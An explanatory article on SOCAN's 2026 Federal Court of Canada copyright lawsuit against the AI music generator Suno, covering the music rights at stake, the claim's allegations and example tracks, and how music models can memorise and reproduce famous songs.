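# SOCAN v. Suno: the Canadian copyright claim over AI-generated music

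## Who are SOCAN and Suno, and which rights does a song carry?

*SOCAN v. Suno* is a copyright lawsuit in the Federal Court of Canada over AI-generated songs. The Society of Composers, Authors and Music Publishers of Canada (SOCAN) filed it on 2 September 2026 against Suno, an American company whose software turns typed requests into finished tracks. SOCAN alleges that Suno generated and streamed tracks that copy songs whose royalties SOCAN collects, and it lists 150 of them. The allegations are unproven.

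### SOCAN and its mandate

SOCAN is a collective society, which licenses and enforces rights for many authors at once. Canadian law requires a radio station, a bar or a streaming service to have permission for every protected song it plays to the public. Since few businesses could negotiate with every writer and few writers could monitor every business, SOCAN offers a licence that lets a business play almost anything for one fee, often paid once a year. According to SOCAN's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the society deducts its operating costs and passes the rest to songwriters, composers and music publishers. A publisher promotes a songwriter's songs and takes a share of their ownership. Some licence fees are negotiated, while others follow a tariff, a set of royalty rates and terms approved by the Copyright Board of Canada, a federal regulator.

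These licences mostly cover the performing right, which is the right to perform a song in public or communicate it to the public, including by streaming. *Proposed Statement of Royalties* (2018), published in the Canada Gazette, the government's official journal, uses the formal wording "communicate to the public by telecommunication". It also includes the right of making available, which means placing a song online so that people can reach it when and where they choose.

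SOCAN holds the performing right by contract. Songwriters sign its *Writer Membership Agreement and Assignment of Performing Rights*. Under an undated specimen of that form, new members assign to SOCAN all the performing rights they still own in songs they have already written, and those in each song they write during the agreement, from the moment they create it. The assignment is exclusive, runs for two years and renews automatically unless one side gives three months' notice. Because an assignment transfers the right, while a simple licence only permits its use, a member cannot separately sell Suno the performing right in a song. SOCAN can sue over that right in its own name, and the member pays none of the legal costs.

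The contract defines "performing" broadly, to include means "now known or later invented", but this determines only what the songwriter has handed over. Whether a stream of an AI-generated track falls within the right depends on the Copyright Act.

SOCAN also administers songs by foreign writers, through reciprocal agreements with societies abroad. Under these agreements, each society collects at home for the others, as SOCAN's *Simplified Distribution Rules 2024* (2024) explain. The partners listed in SOCAN's *Affiliation Agreements with Foreign Performing Rights Societies* (2026) include ASCAP and BMI in the United States, PRS in Britain, SACEM in France, GEMA in Germany and Koda in Denmark. GEMA and Koda have brought their own cases against Suno. The lawsuit's examples are therefore not all Canadian, as Music Business Worldwide's *Now Canada’s SOCAN sues Suno, claiming it illegally copied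 hits* points out. SOCAN calls all the songs it administers its repertoire, and describes that repertoire to the court as "virtually all copyright-protected musical works in current use in Canada".

The legal press report *Canadian music rights org sues AI music generator Suno for copyright infringement* (Mach, 2026) put SOCAN's membership at more than 185,000 when the suit began, while SOCAN's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives more than 200,000. SOCAN collected C$587.1 million in 2025 and distributed C$511.9 million. Digital audio and video services brought in C$232.8 million, about two-fifths of the amount collected and 11.5% more than the year before. SOCAN therefore has a direct financial interest in whether a new kind of streaming platform needs its licence.

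### Suno and its business

Suno has its headquarters in Massachusetts. Its founders started the company in 2022, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s music rights defender sues AI song generator Suno*, and launched the product in 2023. A user types a description of a song and gets a complete track within seconds, without needing to play an instrument or know music theory. Users can also supply their own lyrics or upload audio for the system to work from. The finished audio is called an output in this field.

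Suno has a free plan and paid plans, whose terms Hathout sets out from the company's website in *SOCAN sues generative AI music company Suno*. Suno owns what free users generate, and they may not use it commercially. Paying subscribers get commercial rights to their tracks. Suno warns that tracks made on either plan may not qualify for copyright protection, because American law protects only what a human has created. A subscriber may therefore have Suno's permission to sell a song to which no one holds the copyright. If a track copies an existing song, the owner of that song keeps whatever claim the law gives, regardless of Suno's permission.

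People can also listen to music on Suno. Its "Explore" page lets anyone search for outputs, playlists and creators, and *Innovation Must Respect Human Creativity*, SOCAN's page about the litigation, says the copied songs are easy to find there. This matters to the lawsuit because SOCAN would have a harder time arguing that anyone communicated a song to the public if Suno had only sent each track privately to the person who asked for it.

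Suno has grown quickly. In June, its co-founder and chief executive, Shulman (2026), announced in *The Next Chapter for Suno* that it had raised more than US$400 million at a valuation of US$5.4 billion. That more than doubled its value in seven months, according to Lazarus (2026) in Fortune, who also reports over 100 million lifetime users and two million paying subscribers. Mach puts annual revenue at US$300 million. Lazarus calls the same figure annual recurring revenue, which usually means the current rate of subscription income projected over twelve months, so it may differ from what Suno has collected in any one year. If subscriptions account for all of it, each paying user brings in about US$150 a year. At the exchange rate BetaKit used, US$300 million is about C$415 million, or about 70% of what SOCAN took in during 2025.

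SOCAN estimates in its lawsuit that Suno generates seven million outputs a day. Many of these have little to do with the music business. Shulman writes of birthday songs, group chats set to music and hospice patients leaving songs for their families. The 150 tracks on SOCAN's list, which it describes as a sample, are a tiny fraction of the total and come from an older generation of the technology. A week after the suit began, Suno released new models developed with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno will retire all its earlier models.

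### One song, several rights

"Both Sides Now", one of the songs in the lawsuit, shows how many separate rights a single song can carry. Joni Mitchell wrote it. Judy Collins had the first hit with it, Mitchell released her own version in 1969, and many other singers have recorded it since. They all perform the same musical work, or composition, which consists of the melody, harmony and words. Each version is also a separate recording with its own copyright, usually held by a record company.

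The two copyrights protect against different kinds of copying. A producer who copies three seconds of Mitchell's voice from the 1969 album needs permission from the owner of the recording and the owner of the song. A singer who records a new version of the song takes nothing from the album but reproduces the entire musical work. Similarly, an AI-generated track can follow a song's tune and words without containing sound from any earlier recording.

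This is why SOCAN, which represents writers and publishers, can sue without owning any recordings. Another song in the claim is "Life is a Highway", which Tom Cochrane wrote and first recorded, and which the American band Rascal Flatts later covered. Mach reports that the claim describes one Suno track as "virtually identical" to the Rascal Flatts version. The composition in that version is still Cochrane's, although somebody else owns the recording.

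The copyright in the musical work includes both the performing right and the reproduction right, which is the right to make copies. The music industry also calls the reproduction right the mechanical right. Pressing a vinyl record or offering a download uses this right. Streaming generally uses both rights, because a service has to store a copy of the song on its computers before it can send the song to a listener. According to SOCAN's *FAQ* on reproduction rights, the large platforms have licences for both, and most often they license the reproduction right in a separate deal.

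For "Both Sides Now" in Canada, the rights might lie as follows.

| Right | What it covers | Who may hold or license it in Canada | Does SOCAN sue on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing right in the musical work | Playing the song in public, broadcasting it, streaming it | SOCAN, by assignment from the songwriter or through a foreign society | Yes |
| Reproduction right in the musical work | Copying the song onto a disc, a server or a user's device | The songwriter or a publisher, often through a licensing agency | No |
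| Rights in one recording of the song | Copying or streaming that particular recording | Usually the record company that made it | No |

The middle row is the least settled because it depends on what each songwriter has signed. SOCAN also offers to administer reproduction rights, but members choose whether to use the service and for which songs and territories. Unlike the performing-rights contract, the reproduction-rights agreement gives SOCAN a licence and leaves ownership with the member. Reproduction rights have been a small business for SOCAN so far, worth C$12.7 million in 2025 compared with C$574.4 million for performing rights.

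Most licensing of reproduction rights went through the Canadian Musical Reproduction Rights Agency (CMRRA), which represents the great majority of music publishers doing business in Canada. SOCAN announced that its purchase of the agency had closed on 1 September 2026, the day before it sued Suno. Performing and reproduction rights in Canada now come under one organisation, as Complete Music Update's *Canada’s SOCAN buys CMRRA from SoundExchange* (2026) noted when the parties announced the deal.

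SOCAN nevertheless sued on the performing right alone. To train a music model, a company first has to copy a great many songs, which involves the reproduction right. SOCAN's press release describes the infringement as offering the platform to the Canadian public, using it to generate copies of songs and make them available, and streaming the results. SOCAN also alleges that Suno trained its model on nearly all the music it could find online, without permission, and several news reports, including Hathout's, presented the lawsuit as a complaint about training. But a ruling for SOCAN on the infringement it describes could leave open whether the training was legal in Canada.

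### The Federal Court and the road to trial

The Federal Court is a national trial court that Parliament created. It hears only disputes that federal law assigns to it, including immigration, patent and copyright cases. A copyright owner may sue in a provincial superior court instead, but a Federal Court order applies across the country, which suits a society with a national repertoire. One judge hears the case, without a jury.

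An action begins with a statement of claim, which sets out the facts the plaintiff alleges and the orders it wants. SOCAN's is 42 pages long. After receiving it, a defendant has 30 days to file a statement of defence, and ten more if it first gives notice that it intends to respond, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SOCAN sues Suno, alleges AI company copies Canadian music without paying creators* (2026). The defence must answer the allegations, admitting some and denying others, and the plaintiff may reply. A defendant that thinks the case is in the wrong court, or that the claim sets out no valid legal case, can ask a judge to stop it early. A defendant that files nothing risks a default judgment. On the day of the filing, a Suno spokesperson told Mach only that the company was reviewing the claim.

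The next stage is discovery, in which each side must list the relevant documents it holds, including those that damage its own case, and may question a representative of the other under oath. This can be the most revealing stage of a dispute about an AI system, because the plaintiff may see records that the company has never published. SOCAN has said it expects more unauthorised outputs and activities to come to light as the litigation proceeds, and it has reserved the right to add songs. Discovery is also slow and expensive, and the parties often argue before a judge over how much each must disclose.

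The parties then exchange expert reports, probably from musicologists on how closely the tracks match the songs and from computer scientists on how the model produced them. At a pre-trial conference, the court narrows the issues and explores whether the two sides can settle. SOCAN has proposed Toronto as the place of trial. At trial, it would have to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that its account is more likely true than not. The court can also split such a case, deciding first whether the defendant infringed and later how much it owes. The losing side may appeal to the Federal Court of Appeal and then, with permission, to the Supreme Court of Canada.

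This process commonly takes years, and most lawsuits settle before trial. As of 4 December 2026, three months after the filing, SOCAN had listed no further press releases about the case.

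## What does SOCAN's statement of claim allege?

SOCAN begins its statement of claim with what it calls "a simple principle: technological innovation does not displace copyright" (quoted in Music Business Worldwide). It argues that a track which follows the tune and words of a protected song is a copy of that song, however it was made, and that a company streaming the track to the public needs the same licence as any other streaming service. On that view, Suno is in much the same position as a website that streams unlicensed covers by a human band. SOCAN does not ask the Federal Court for a new rule about AI.

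### The acts SOCAN calls infringement

SOCAN objects to a series of acts that starts with Suno opening its service to Canadians and ends with the transfer of tracks to other platforms. SOCAN's press release covers Suno's own acts. Mach adds the allegations involving users and other companies.

SOCAN's first allegation is that Suno infringes merely by offering its platform to the Canadian public. As Mach describes the allegation, Suno makes SOCAN members' music available to users, who draw on it to generate their own tracks. This may be the most ambitious part of the claim, because it could apply before a user has typed anything. SOCAN would presumably have to persuade the court that Suno offers users the songs themselves, not just a tool that sometimes reproduces them.

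SOCAN also alleges that Suno uses the platform to generate outputs that copy songs in the repertoire. Generating a track looks more like making a copy than performing a song, and SOCAN is not suing over the reproduction right, which covers copying. However, SOCAN's press release pairs generating the outputs with making them available, which the performing right covers. The claim is therefore easier to argue for a track on a public page than for one that only its maker heard.

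SOCAN also alleges that Suno streams finished tracks on request to "users in Canada and around the world", much as Spotify does. All 150 tracks on SOCAN's list were publicly available on the platform, so SOCAN does not need access to private accounts to show that the public could hear them.

According to Mach, SOCAN also objects to Suno letting users upload their tracks to Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube. There, the user chooses to upload the track and another company streams it. The large platforms generally have licences from SOCAN, so Suno may answer that they have already paid for those streams. Even so, the royalties could go to the wrong person if the platform does not recognise the song and treats the uploader as its writer.

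The last act on Mach's list is letting users remix existing songs. Remixing could multiply the copying, since a melody Suno has reproduced once can appear in any number of new versions.

To hold Suno responsible for what its users do, SOCAN will probably rely on authorization, which in Canadian copyright law means sanctioning, approving or countenancing another person's infringement. The wording Mach quotes from the claim suggests this, since it alleges that Suno "encourages, or at least exhibits indifference to" its users' infringement, while "purporting to hide behind its terms of use". Companies often use such terms to make users promise to respect copyright. SOCAN alleges that Suno relied on its terms when it should have taken active steps to prevent infringement.

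SOCAN also accuses Suno, in passages that Hathout quotes, of having "intentionally built its business on the backs of music creators" and of having known all along that it needed a licence. Hypebot's *SOCAN Sues Suno Over Alleged Copyright Infringement* cites comments that Andrea Kokonis, the chief legal officer of SOCAN, made to Billboard Canada. Kokonis dated Suno's Canadian launch to December 2023, said the company had not asked SOCAN for permission, and added that discussions after the launch had failed to settle the matter. If that is right, Suno has known at least since those discussions that SOCAN objected, though it could still have believed that the law did not require a licence.

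SOCAN cites Suno's guardrails, the filters meant to stop the service from reproducing protected works, as further evidence of Suno's knowledge. It calls them "woefully inadequate" and argues, in a passage that Music Business Worldwide quotes, that adding them years after the launch confirms that Suno is aware of "the infringing nature of its business model". That inference is open to challenge, since a company may add a filter as a precaution or because a business partner insists on one. The timing better supports another point in the same passage, that Suno could have acted much earlier.

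### The 150 tracks

The 150 outputs draw on 137 songs, by Music Business Worldwide's count. If each output copies a single song, at least 124 of the songs appear on the list only once. BetaKit wrote of "more than 150 Canadian artists", but 150 is the number of outputs, and some of the songs come from abroad.

SOCAN describes the 150 examples in its claim as "just the tip of the iceberg". BNN Bloomberg reports that SOCAN had identified hundreds of outputs with elements substantially similar to songs in its repertoire.

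It is unknown how many of Suno's tracks reproduce existing songs. SOCAN's examples are not a random sample. It presents them as tracks that anyone can find by searching Suno's public "Explore" page, where a search most easily finds tracks that users named after famous songs. These examples can show that Suno reproduces existing songs and that the results are public, but not how often this happens. At SOCAN's own estimate of seven million outputs a day, Suno generates 150 tracks in about two seconds. The passages of the claim quoted in the press do not call the copying "systematic" or describe it as being on a "massive scale", although SOCAN does use the phrase "mass ingestion" about the training.

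The court has to decide infringement by comparing each track with the song that SOCAN says it copies, not by the overall rate of copying. If Suno streamed one unlicensed copy of "Life is a Highway", the millions of original songs on the platform would be no defence.

SOCAN calls the outputs "identical or similar" to its songs in the press release and "identical or substantially similar" on its litigation page, where it also writes that they contain "the entirety or a substantial part" of the songs. The last phrase is the closest to the test in the Copyright Act, which protects a whole work and any substantial part of it. A track that only shares a mood or style with a known song would not meet that test.

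### Three songs in detail

SOCAN supports the claim with sheet music for a handful of songs. It prints each original on a staff above the Suno track and marks exact matches of melody and harmony in red. It has also posted audio of five Suno tracks on its litigation page so that visitors can compare them with the originals.

Sheet music suits this lawsuit because SOCAN is suing over compositions, and a transcription keeps the notes and words but leaves out the singer's voice, the instruments and the production. Whoever prepares one has to judge by ear which notes the singer is aiming at and choose which passages to print. The transcriptions here are SOCAN's, and Suno can have its own expert prepare others or point to passages where the two songs differ.

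SOCAN alleges that a user gave Suno only the lyrics of Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now" and received a track "virtually identical" to the original in melody, harmony and lyrics. The matching lyrics are unsurprising because the user supplied them, but the melody is much harder to explain. Lyrics suggest a rhythm and perhaps a mood, but they don't specify the notes, so a composer who had never heard the song could set them to many different tunes. If SOCAN is right about the input, the tune must have come from Suno's system, and a long series of exact matches is very unlikely to be a coincidence. This makes "Both Sides Now" the strongest of the published examples. It also makes the user's exact input an important fact, which Suno's records may be able to confirm.

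SOCAN lists "Life is a Highway" under Tom Cochrane's name on the litigation page, but its claim compares the Suno track with the later cover by Rascal Flatts, which many people know from the soundtrack of the film *Cars*. BetaKit, which reproduced part of the sheet music, describes Suno clips of this kind as playing "nearly note-for-note and word-for-word" replicas. Both versions use Cochrane's composition, so SOCAN gains nothing from any likeness to the band's guitars or voices. But a close likeness to one particular recording would suggest that Suno's system had processed that recording, either in training or because a user uploaded it.

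**"Sk8er Boi".** The third track is a K-pop-style version of Avril Lavigne's hit. SOCAN again calls it "virtually identical" to the original, except that some of the lyrics are replaced with "their Korean equivalents". SOCAN's sheet music shows the Korean words in italicized Latin letters. The new language and style make the track sound less like Lavigne's recording, but they don't change the melody, which SOCAN wants the court to compare.

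This track is titled "Sk8er Boi (K-pop remix) (Avril Lavigne cover)", and reports differ on who chose the title. Music Business Worldwide calls it Suno's "own apparent title", and Stereogum's *Ripioffs Of Hits Cited In SOCAN's Lawsuit Against Suno* (2026) gives it as the title of Suno's version. Schwarzkopp's *Kanadische Verwertungsgesellschaft SOCAN verklagt Suno* (2026) attributes it to the user. If the user wrote it, the title is good evidence that the user set out to copy the song, and Suno can argue that the user is responsible. The title also helps SOCAN, because it means that Suno streamed a track that openly named the song and the singer.

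The published accounts describe what the user entered for "Both Sides Now", but only the result for the other two songs, so the user may have uploaded audio for those. If the user uploaded "Sk8er Boi" and asked for a K-pop version, the melody came from the user, and the track would be weak evidence of what the model learned in training. SOCAN might still win on such a track, because it is suing over the streaming of a copy, however the copy was made. The source of the melody would matter more to whether Suno or the user is to blame.

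The remaining examples include Nickelback's 2005 rock hit "Photograph", which BNN Bloomberg mentions. The other tracks on SOCAN's page match "Femme Like U" by K.Maro, "Passing Out in America" by Alexisonfire and "S.O.S. d'un terrien en détresse", a song from the rock opera *Starmania* that the French singer Daniel Balavoine performed. Michel Berger and Luc Plamondon wrote *Starmania*, so SOCAN is defending their work, not Balavoine's performance.

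### Training as background

SOCAN alleges that Suno built its model through "mass ingestion, copying, and processing" of "virtually all" music files of reasonable quality on the internet. According to Music Business Worldwide, SOCAN took this description of the files from Suno's own account of its training data. Suno states on its website that it trains on "publicly available music files and related metadata" from other people's websites, BNN Bloomberg reports. Suno therefore acknowledges using music from the open internet, but not that it needed permission or used any particular song on SOCAN's list.

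The amount of music is less clear. The claim refers to "at least hundreds of millions of audio files". Music Business Worldwide presents this as SOCAN's figure, whereas Schwarzkopp's wording suggests it comes from Suno.

Singh (2026), in *SOCAN sues AI music platform Suno over allegedly infringing music outputs*, and Music Business Worldwide correctly describe the lawsuit as one over Suno's outputs. Mach's and Hathout's reports open by presenting it as one over training. The mistake is understandable, because SOCAN complains about the training in its press release a few lines before it turns to the lawsuit. But SOCAN does not include the training under the heading "Allegations of infringement".

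SOCAN's alternative request for a fixed sum per song also suggests that its lawsuit is about Suno's outputs rather than its training. The request covers the 137 songs that SOCAN found in outputs. In a lawsuit over training, SOCAN would have had reason to count every song in its repertoire that Suno had copied for training, whether or not the song appeared in a track.

The training still matters to the case because SOCAN has to connect each output to the earlier song. Copyright forbids copying, so two people who independently write the same tune do not infringe each other's rights. If Suno trained on nearly all the music online, it very probably trained on "Both Sides Now", which would explain how a user who typed only the words got the melody too. The allegation about training also fits SOCAN's account that Suno knew whose work it was using.

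SOCAN has only partly explained why its claim leaves out training. It says on its litigation page that the case "focuses on clear, documented examples of outputs", and that these are only a subset of the activities it considers infringing. It declines to comment on anything outside the claim. So it has not conceded that the training was lawful.

Other reasons can only be inferred, and the most likely is ownership. SOCAN holds the performing right for its whole repertoire but administers reproduction rights for only some members, and its purchase of CMRRA had only just closed. The two organisations were still settling their new structure three weeks later, when SOCAN announced on 24 September that Veronica Syrtash would become CMRRA's first chief business officer for reproduction rights.

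Geography was probably a factor too, because Suno may well have done all its training on computers outside Canada, and Canadian copyright law generally does not cover copying done entirely in another country. Streaming to a listener in Toronto has a much clearer link to Canada.

Suing over outputs also has practical advantages. Anyone can listen to the 150 tracks and judge them, whereas Suno holds the records of what went into the model. A case about training would also draw the court into a political argument over whether AI developers should have an exception from copyright. SOCAN launched a national campaign against such an exception earlier in 2026, according to BetaKit.

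If Suno trained on a songwriter's work but never produced a track resembling it, a SOCAN victory over the 150 tracks would bring no direct compensation for that training.

### What SOCAN wants and where the case stands

SOCAN asks the court to stop the alleged infringement and to award damages, a share of Suno's profits and punitive damages. In public, its representatives talk mostly about licensing. In a video interview that Stereogum quotes, chief executive Jennifer Brown said that under a typical licensing agreement "a portion of the subscription revenue would go to the creators", and complained that in Canada Suno is "not paying anybody". SOCAN says on its litigation page that it has never licensed Suno or received royalties from it.

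Kokonis told Hemmadi (2026), in *Canadian music group sues AI firm Suno for copyright infringement*, that a second aim was to "send a signal to AI services" that using music without permission has consequences. SOCAN also argues on the litigation page that Suno's outputs act as substitutes for original works and reduce what songwriters can earn. A licence would bring in money to offset that loss, but people could still listen to Suno's tracks instead of songs by SOCAN's members. SOCAN says it supports lawful, transparent and fair AI and is looking for partners who respect music creators' rights. These statements and the earlier talks suggest that it would accept a licensed Suno in Canada on the right terms.

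Schwarzkopp reports that SOCAN filed the claim at the Federal Court in Toronto. Casey Chisick, Eric Mayzel, Andrew Skodyn and Katherine Graham of the law firm Cassels Brock & Blackwell represent SOCAN. SOCAN's press release and litigation page do not give the court's file number.

Suno has said almost nothing in public about the Canadian case. A week after the filing, it had not answered a request for comment for Now Toronto's *SOCAN is suing Suno over AI-generated music*. Suno's deadline for filing a defence depends on when it received the claim. If SOCAN delivered the claim on the day it filed, the 30 days for a defence and the optional ten more ran out in mid-October. Delivery to a company in another country can take longer, and the parties to a large lawsuit often agree to extend the deadline.

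By early December 2026, neither SOCAN nor the press had reported a statement of defence, an attempt by Suno to have the case dismissed or moved, a settlement or a trial date. Suno may have filed documents that went unreported, since reporters seldom cover routine filings. No court is known to have ruled on any of SOCAN's allegations.

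## Why can Suno reproduce an existing song?

A Suno track can reproduce an existing song because the model learned that song in training, or because a user uploaded a recording of it. Suno has published no technical report (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*), so most of the technical explanation below is based on models whose developers have described them.

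### From sound to codes and back

Digital audio is a list of numbers, tens of thousands per second, that trace the shape of a sound wave. Generating them one by one would be very slow, so most music models work with a shorter description. A program called an encoder turns the audio into compact codes, and a matching decoder turns the codes back into sound. Developers train the pair on real recordings until the rebuilt audio comes close to the original.

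Modrzejewski and colleagues give the figures for MusicGen, an open model from 2023. Its encoder cuts each second of audio into 50 slices and describes each slice with four codes, each chosen from a table of 2,048. This reduces each second from 32,000 numbers to 200 codes, so a 30-second clip becomes 6,000 codes. The first code in a slice describes the sound roughly, and the other three refine the description.

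A separate neural network learns to produce new codes. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. In one common design, the network works much like the language models behind chatbots. During training, it predicts the next code in a real recording, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right code more likely. The trained network generates a track by predicting one code after another.

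The main alternative is diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to the compressed version of a recording, and the network learns to remove the noise. To make a new track, the network starts with pure noise and cleans it up over many steps. Several recent song generators combine the two designs. A language model plans the whole song, sometimes including the melody, and a diffusion-type model fills in the sound.

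During training, the network also receives text with each recording, such as a style description and the lyrics, and learns which sounds tend to go with which text. This is called conditioning. When a user later enters lyrics and style tags, that text steers the network towards sounds that went with similar text in training.

None of these published designs looks up songs in a library of recordings. If the user supplies no audio, any melody the model reproduces has to come from its weights.

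| Step | What is known of Suno |
|---|---|
| Compressing audio into codes | Undisclosed, but nearly all published models do it |
| Training a neural network on recordings | Suno admits it |
| Predicting codes, removing noise, or both | Undisclosed |
| Steering the result with lyrics and style | Suno admits that users can specify both, but has not explained how the model uses them |
| Turning the result back into sound | Suno admits that the model produces audio, but has not described the method |

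### What Suno admits about its training data

The admissions in the table come from a Massachusetts lawsuit in which companies belonging to Universal and Sony are suing Suno over recordings. In its answer of 1 September 2026, the day before SOCAN sued, Suno (2026) admits that it built its model by "showing the program tens of millions of instances of different kinds of recordings". It says the recordings came from publicly available sources and that the model derived "statistical insights" from them about how recordings sound. Suno also mentions further technical refinements in training but doesn't describe them.

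Suno also admits that it took audio from YouTube with yt-dlp, a free program for downloading video and sound from websites. It had already told the record companies this in May 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*, but the September filing made it a formal admission. Suno does not state in the filing what share of its training data came from YouTube.

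SOCAN's figure of "at least hundreds of millions of audio files" is considerably higher than Suno's tens of millions. The two figures may cover different things, since one recording can exist online as many files. They may also refer to different periods. Suno was already using the phrase "tens of millions of recordings" in 2024, as 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained* reported, and it has released several models since. SOCAN may also have estimated too high. Suno knows the total but has asked the American court to keep it confidential because disclosure could hurt its competitive position, according to Loudest's *Suno Urges Court To Block UMG And Sony’s Bid*. The record companies oppose the request.

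For the 137 songs in SOCAN's claim, the total matters less than whether each song was in the training data and how many times.

### Why famous songs are most exposed

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular training examples, or close versions of them. It can arise without anyone intending it. Training adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions, and for most music the best way to do that is to learn general patterns, such as common chord sequences or the way a chorus follows a verse. But when the same passage appears many times in the training data, memorising it also improves the predictions.

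*Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) explains that research on image generators has found that duplicates in the training data increase memorisation, and that a very specific caption can trigger it. A hit song is likely to have many near-duplicates online, which may include remasters, live versions, lyric videos, karaoke tracks and hundreds of amateur covers. A developer can delete identical files fairly easily, but the covers remain, and they share roughly the same melody and words while the voices and instruments differ. A model trained on them could plausibly learn the composition better than it learns any one recording. That would fit SOCAN's examples, which follow the notes and words of famous songs, sometimes in another style.

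The record companies argue that similarities between Suno's outputs and their recordings show that Suno trained on those recordings. Suno denies this in its American filing, and could be right in a given case if the model had learned the tune from someone else's cover. That would help Suno against the owner of the original recording, but much less against the songwriter, whose composition is also in the cover.

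Lyrics can lead the model to reproduce a melody because it learned the two together. Unlike a style tag such as "folk ballad", which fits thousands of recordings, a full verse of "Both Sides Now" fits one song. If that verse appeared many times in the training data, nearly always with the same tune, the most likely notes for those words are Joni Mitchell's. In a model that predicts codes in order, every phrase it gets right also makes the next one easier to predict. SOCAN's allegation that a user typed only the lyrics and got the tune back is therefore technically plausible, although SOCAN still has to prove it.

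### What researchers have measured

Researchers who measure memorisation have to distinguish copying from ordinary resemblance. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), a study of software that generates notes instead of audio, compares melodies as strings of symbols. Their similarity is one minus the error rate, which depends on how many symbols have to change to turn one string into the other. The researchers then compare each generated melody with the two training songs closest to it. If it is extremely close to one and far from the other, the model has probably copied it. If it is about equally close to both, the resemblance more likely comes from a common musical pattern. An expert could test SOCAN's sheet music in a similar way, by checking whether the matching passages also occur in other songs.

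Roh and colleagues provided the most direct evidence about lyrics in 2025, when they found that the exact words of a popular song could lead YuE, an open song generator, to reproduce the song. They also found that the lyric filters of commercial services, including Suno, were unreliable. Vohra and colleagues note that this study and two others on imitation in music models each covered fewer than 50 songs, so they show that the problem exists but provide little evidence of how common it is.

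In a larger follow-up test, Vohra and colleagues took the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs, 20 each by 100 artists, and disguised any mention of the artists' own names. They gave the lyrics to ACE-Step 1.5, another open model, without naming an artist or a style. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity identified the right artist 34.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% for one based only on which words the lyrics contained and 1% for guessing. Some of this information reached the finished audio, where a similar classifier was right 10.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% on the original recordings.

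The same study also tested whether ACE-Step reproduced the original songs. It used software that recognises different versions of a song to compare each generated track with all 2,000 originals. In the ordinary setting, where ACE-Step first writes a style description based on the lyrics, the track's original was among the ten closest matches 5.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. With the style description switched off, the figure fell to 2.2%. The researchers listened to some of the matches and found that these resembled the originals in melody and structure but often had a different kind of voice or different instruments, much as a cover version might.

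So the software could not recognise most of the songs in the output, even though all of them were well known. The 5.5% is also an imprecise measure of copying, because two tracks with the same words may have similar phrasing and structure without sharing a tune, and a match in the top ten may still be a loose one. ACE-Step's developers have not documented the 1.8 million songs it was trained on, so Vohra and colleagues could not check which of the 2,000 were among them. Suno trained a different model on far more music, so its rate could be higher or lower.

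*YuE* (2025) is more reassuring, concluding that its model recombines what it has learned and does not memorise whole pieces. Yuan and colleagues asked the model to regenerate 1,200 pieces from its training data, using the original lyrics and 30 seconds of audio, conditions that should encourage memorisation. Even the top 1% of similarity scores between the training pieces and the generated ones were well below the scores for real cover versions.

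This contradicts the finding by Roh and colleagues less than it first appears to. Pairing every training piece with every generated piece gives 1.44 million comparisons, and the top 1% contains 14,400 of them. If YuE had copied 50 songs almost exactly, those pairs would make up about a third of 1% of the scores examined and would hardly affect the overall result. The test can show that YuE does not copy routinely, but it cannot rule out that YuE copies a few very famous songs, which is the kind of copying SOCAN alleges against Suno.

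Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training or by intervening while the model is composing. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (Messina et al., 2025) reports that steering an open audio model away from memorised content reduced copying. Suno has not published a memorisation test of any of its models. The nearest thing to a public finding is the Munich court's July 2026 ruling, which is not final, on six songs and two older Suno models.

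### Recalled by the model or supplied by the user?

Suno can also copy a song without having memorised it, because users can supply the music. Its Covers feature makes a new version of an uploaded audio file or of a track already on the platform. Suno said in its American filing that guardrails are meant to stop people from uploading audio they do not own.

Suno has not explained how Covers works. Published models that make cover versions extract the melody from the reference recording and feed it to the network along with the lyrics and style, so the network can follow a song that was not in its training data. The title of the K-pop "Sk8er Boi" includes the words "Avril Lavigne cover", which might mean that the user uploaded her recording, but people also call a track a cover when they have only pasted in the lyrics.

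Both explanations can apply to the same track. One user's lyrics might lead the model to reproduce a melody it memorised, and a second user might then make a cover of that track in another style. The second track would have an audio input on record, even though the tune came from the model. To find the tune's source, someone would have to trace the track back through every earlier version.

Suno's records would be the best evidence. For each of the 150 tracks, SOCAN will presumably want to see the text the user entered, any uploaded audio, any earlier track it was based on, the date and the model version. If the records are complete and show only text input, a long and exact match almost certainly came from the model. An upload of the same song would suggest that the match came from the user's audio. Suno has not said how long it keeps these records.

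An expert could also repeat the experiment by giving the same lyrics, without audio, to the same version of the model many times and in several styles. If the tune kept returning, the model must have learned it. If it didn't, that would prove less, because generation involves chance and a model may reproduce a song only occasionally. The test requires the old model, and Suno is retiring its earlier models from public use, so SOCAN has reason to ask Suno to preserve working copies.

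The audio is less conclusive. Even if a track has the same tempo, key and small vocal details as one famous recording, the likeness could come from training or from an upload. Training records would help, since a model can't have memorised a song if no version of it was in the training data.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) shows that a developer with full records can tell whether a reproduction came from the model's training data or its inputs. The researchers used a model that generates stems, the individual instrument or voice tracks of a song, and logged all the audio they gave it. They searched the training data for matches to every generated stem and asked listeners to judge the closest ones, counting a match as memorisation only if the stem reproduced something other than its own inputs. The log already named the owner of the reproduced material in every case but one, which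 occurred when the researchers reused the exact training conditions. Suno may be able to run such an audit, but SOCAN cannot without Suno's data.

### The guardrails

Suno described its safeguards on 6 August 2026, four weeks before SOCAN sued. *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026) uses the name "Original Creation, By Design" for training methods meant to reduce unauthorised reproductions. The only example it gives is that Suno left artists' names out of the descriptions that accompany Suno's training recordings. If a user's prompt names an artist, Suno replaces the name with a description of musical characteristics.

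Some American musicians dispute this account. In a proposed class action filed on 31 August, they allege that Suno "built and trained a model to index musicians by name", as Hathout reports. No court has ruled on that allegation.

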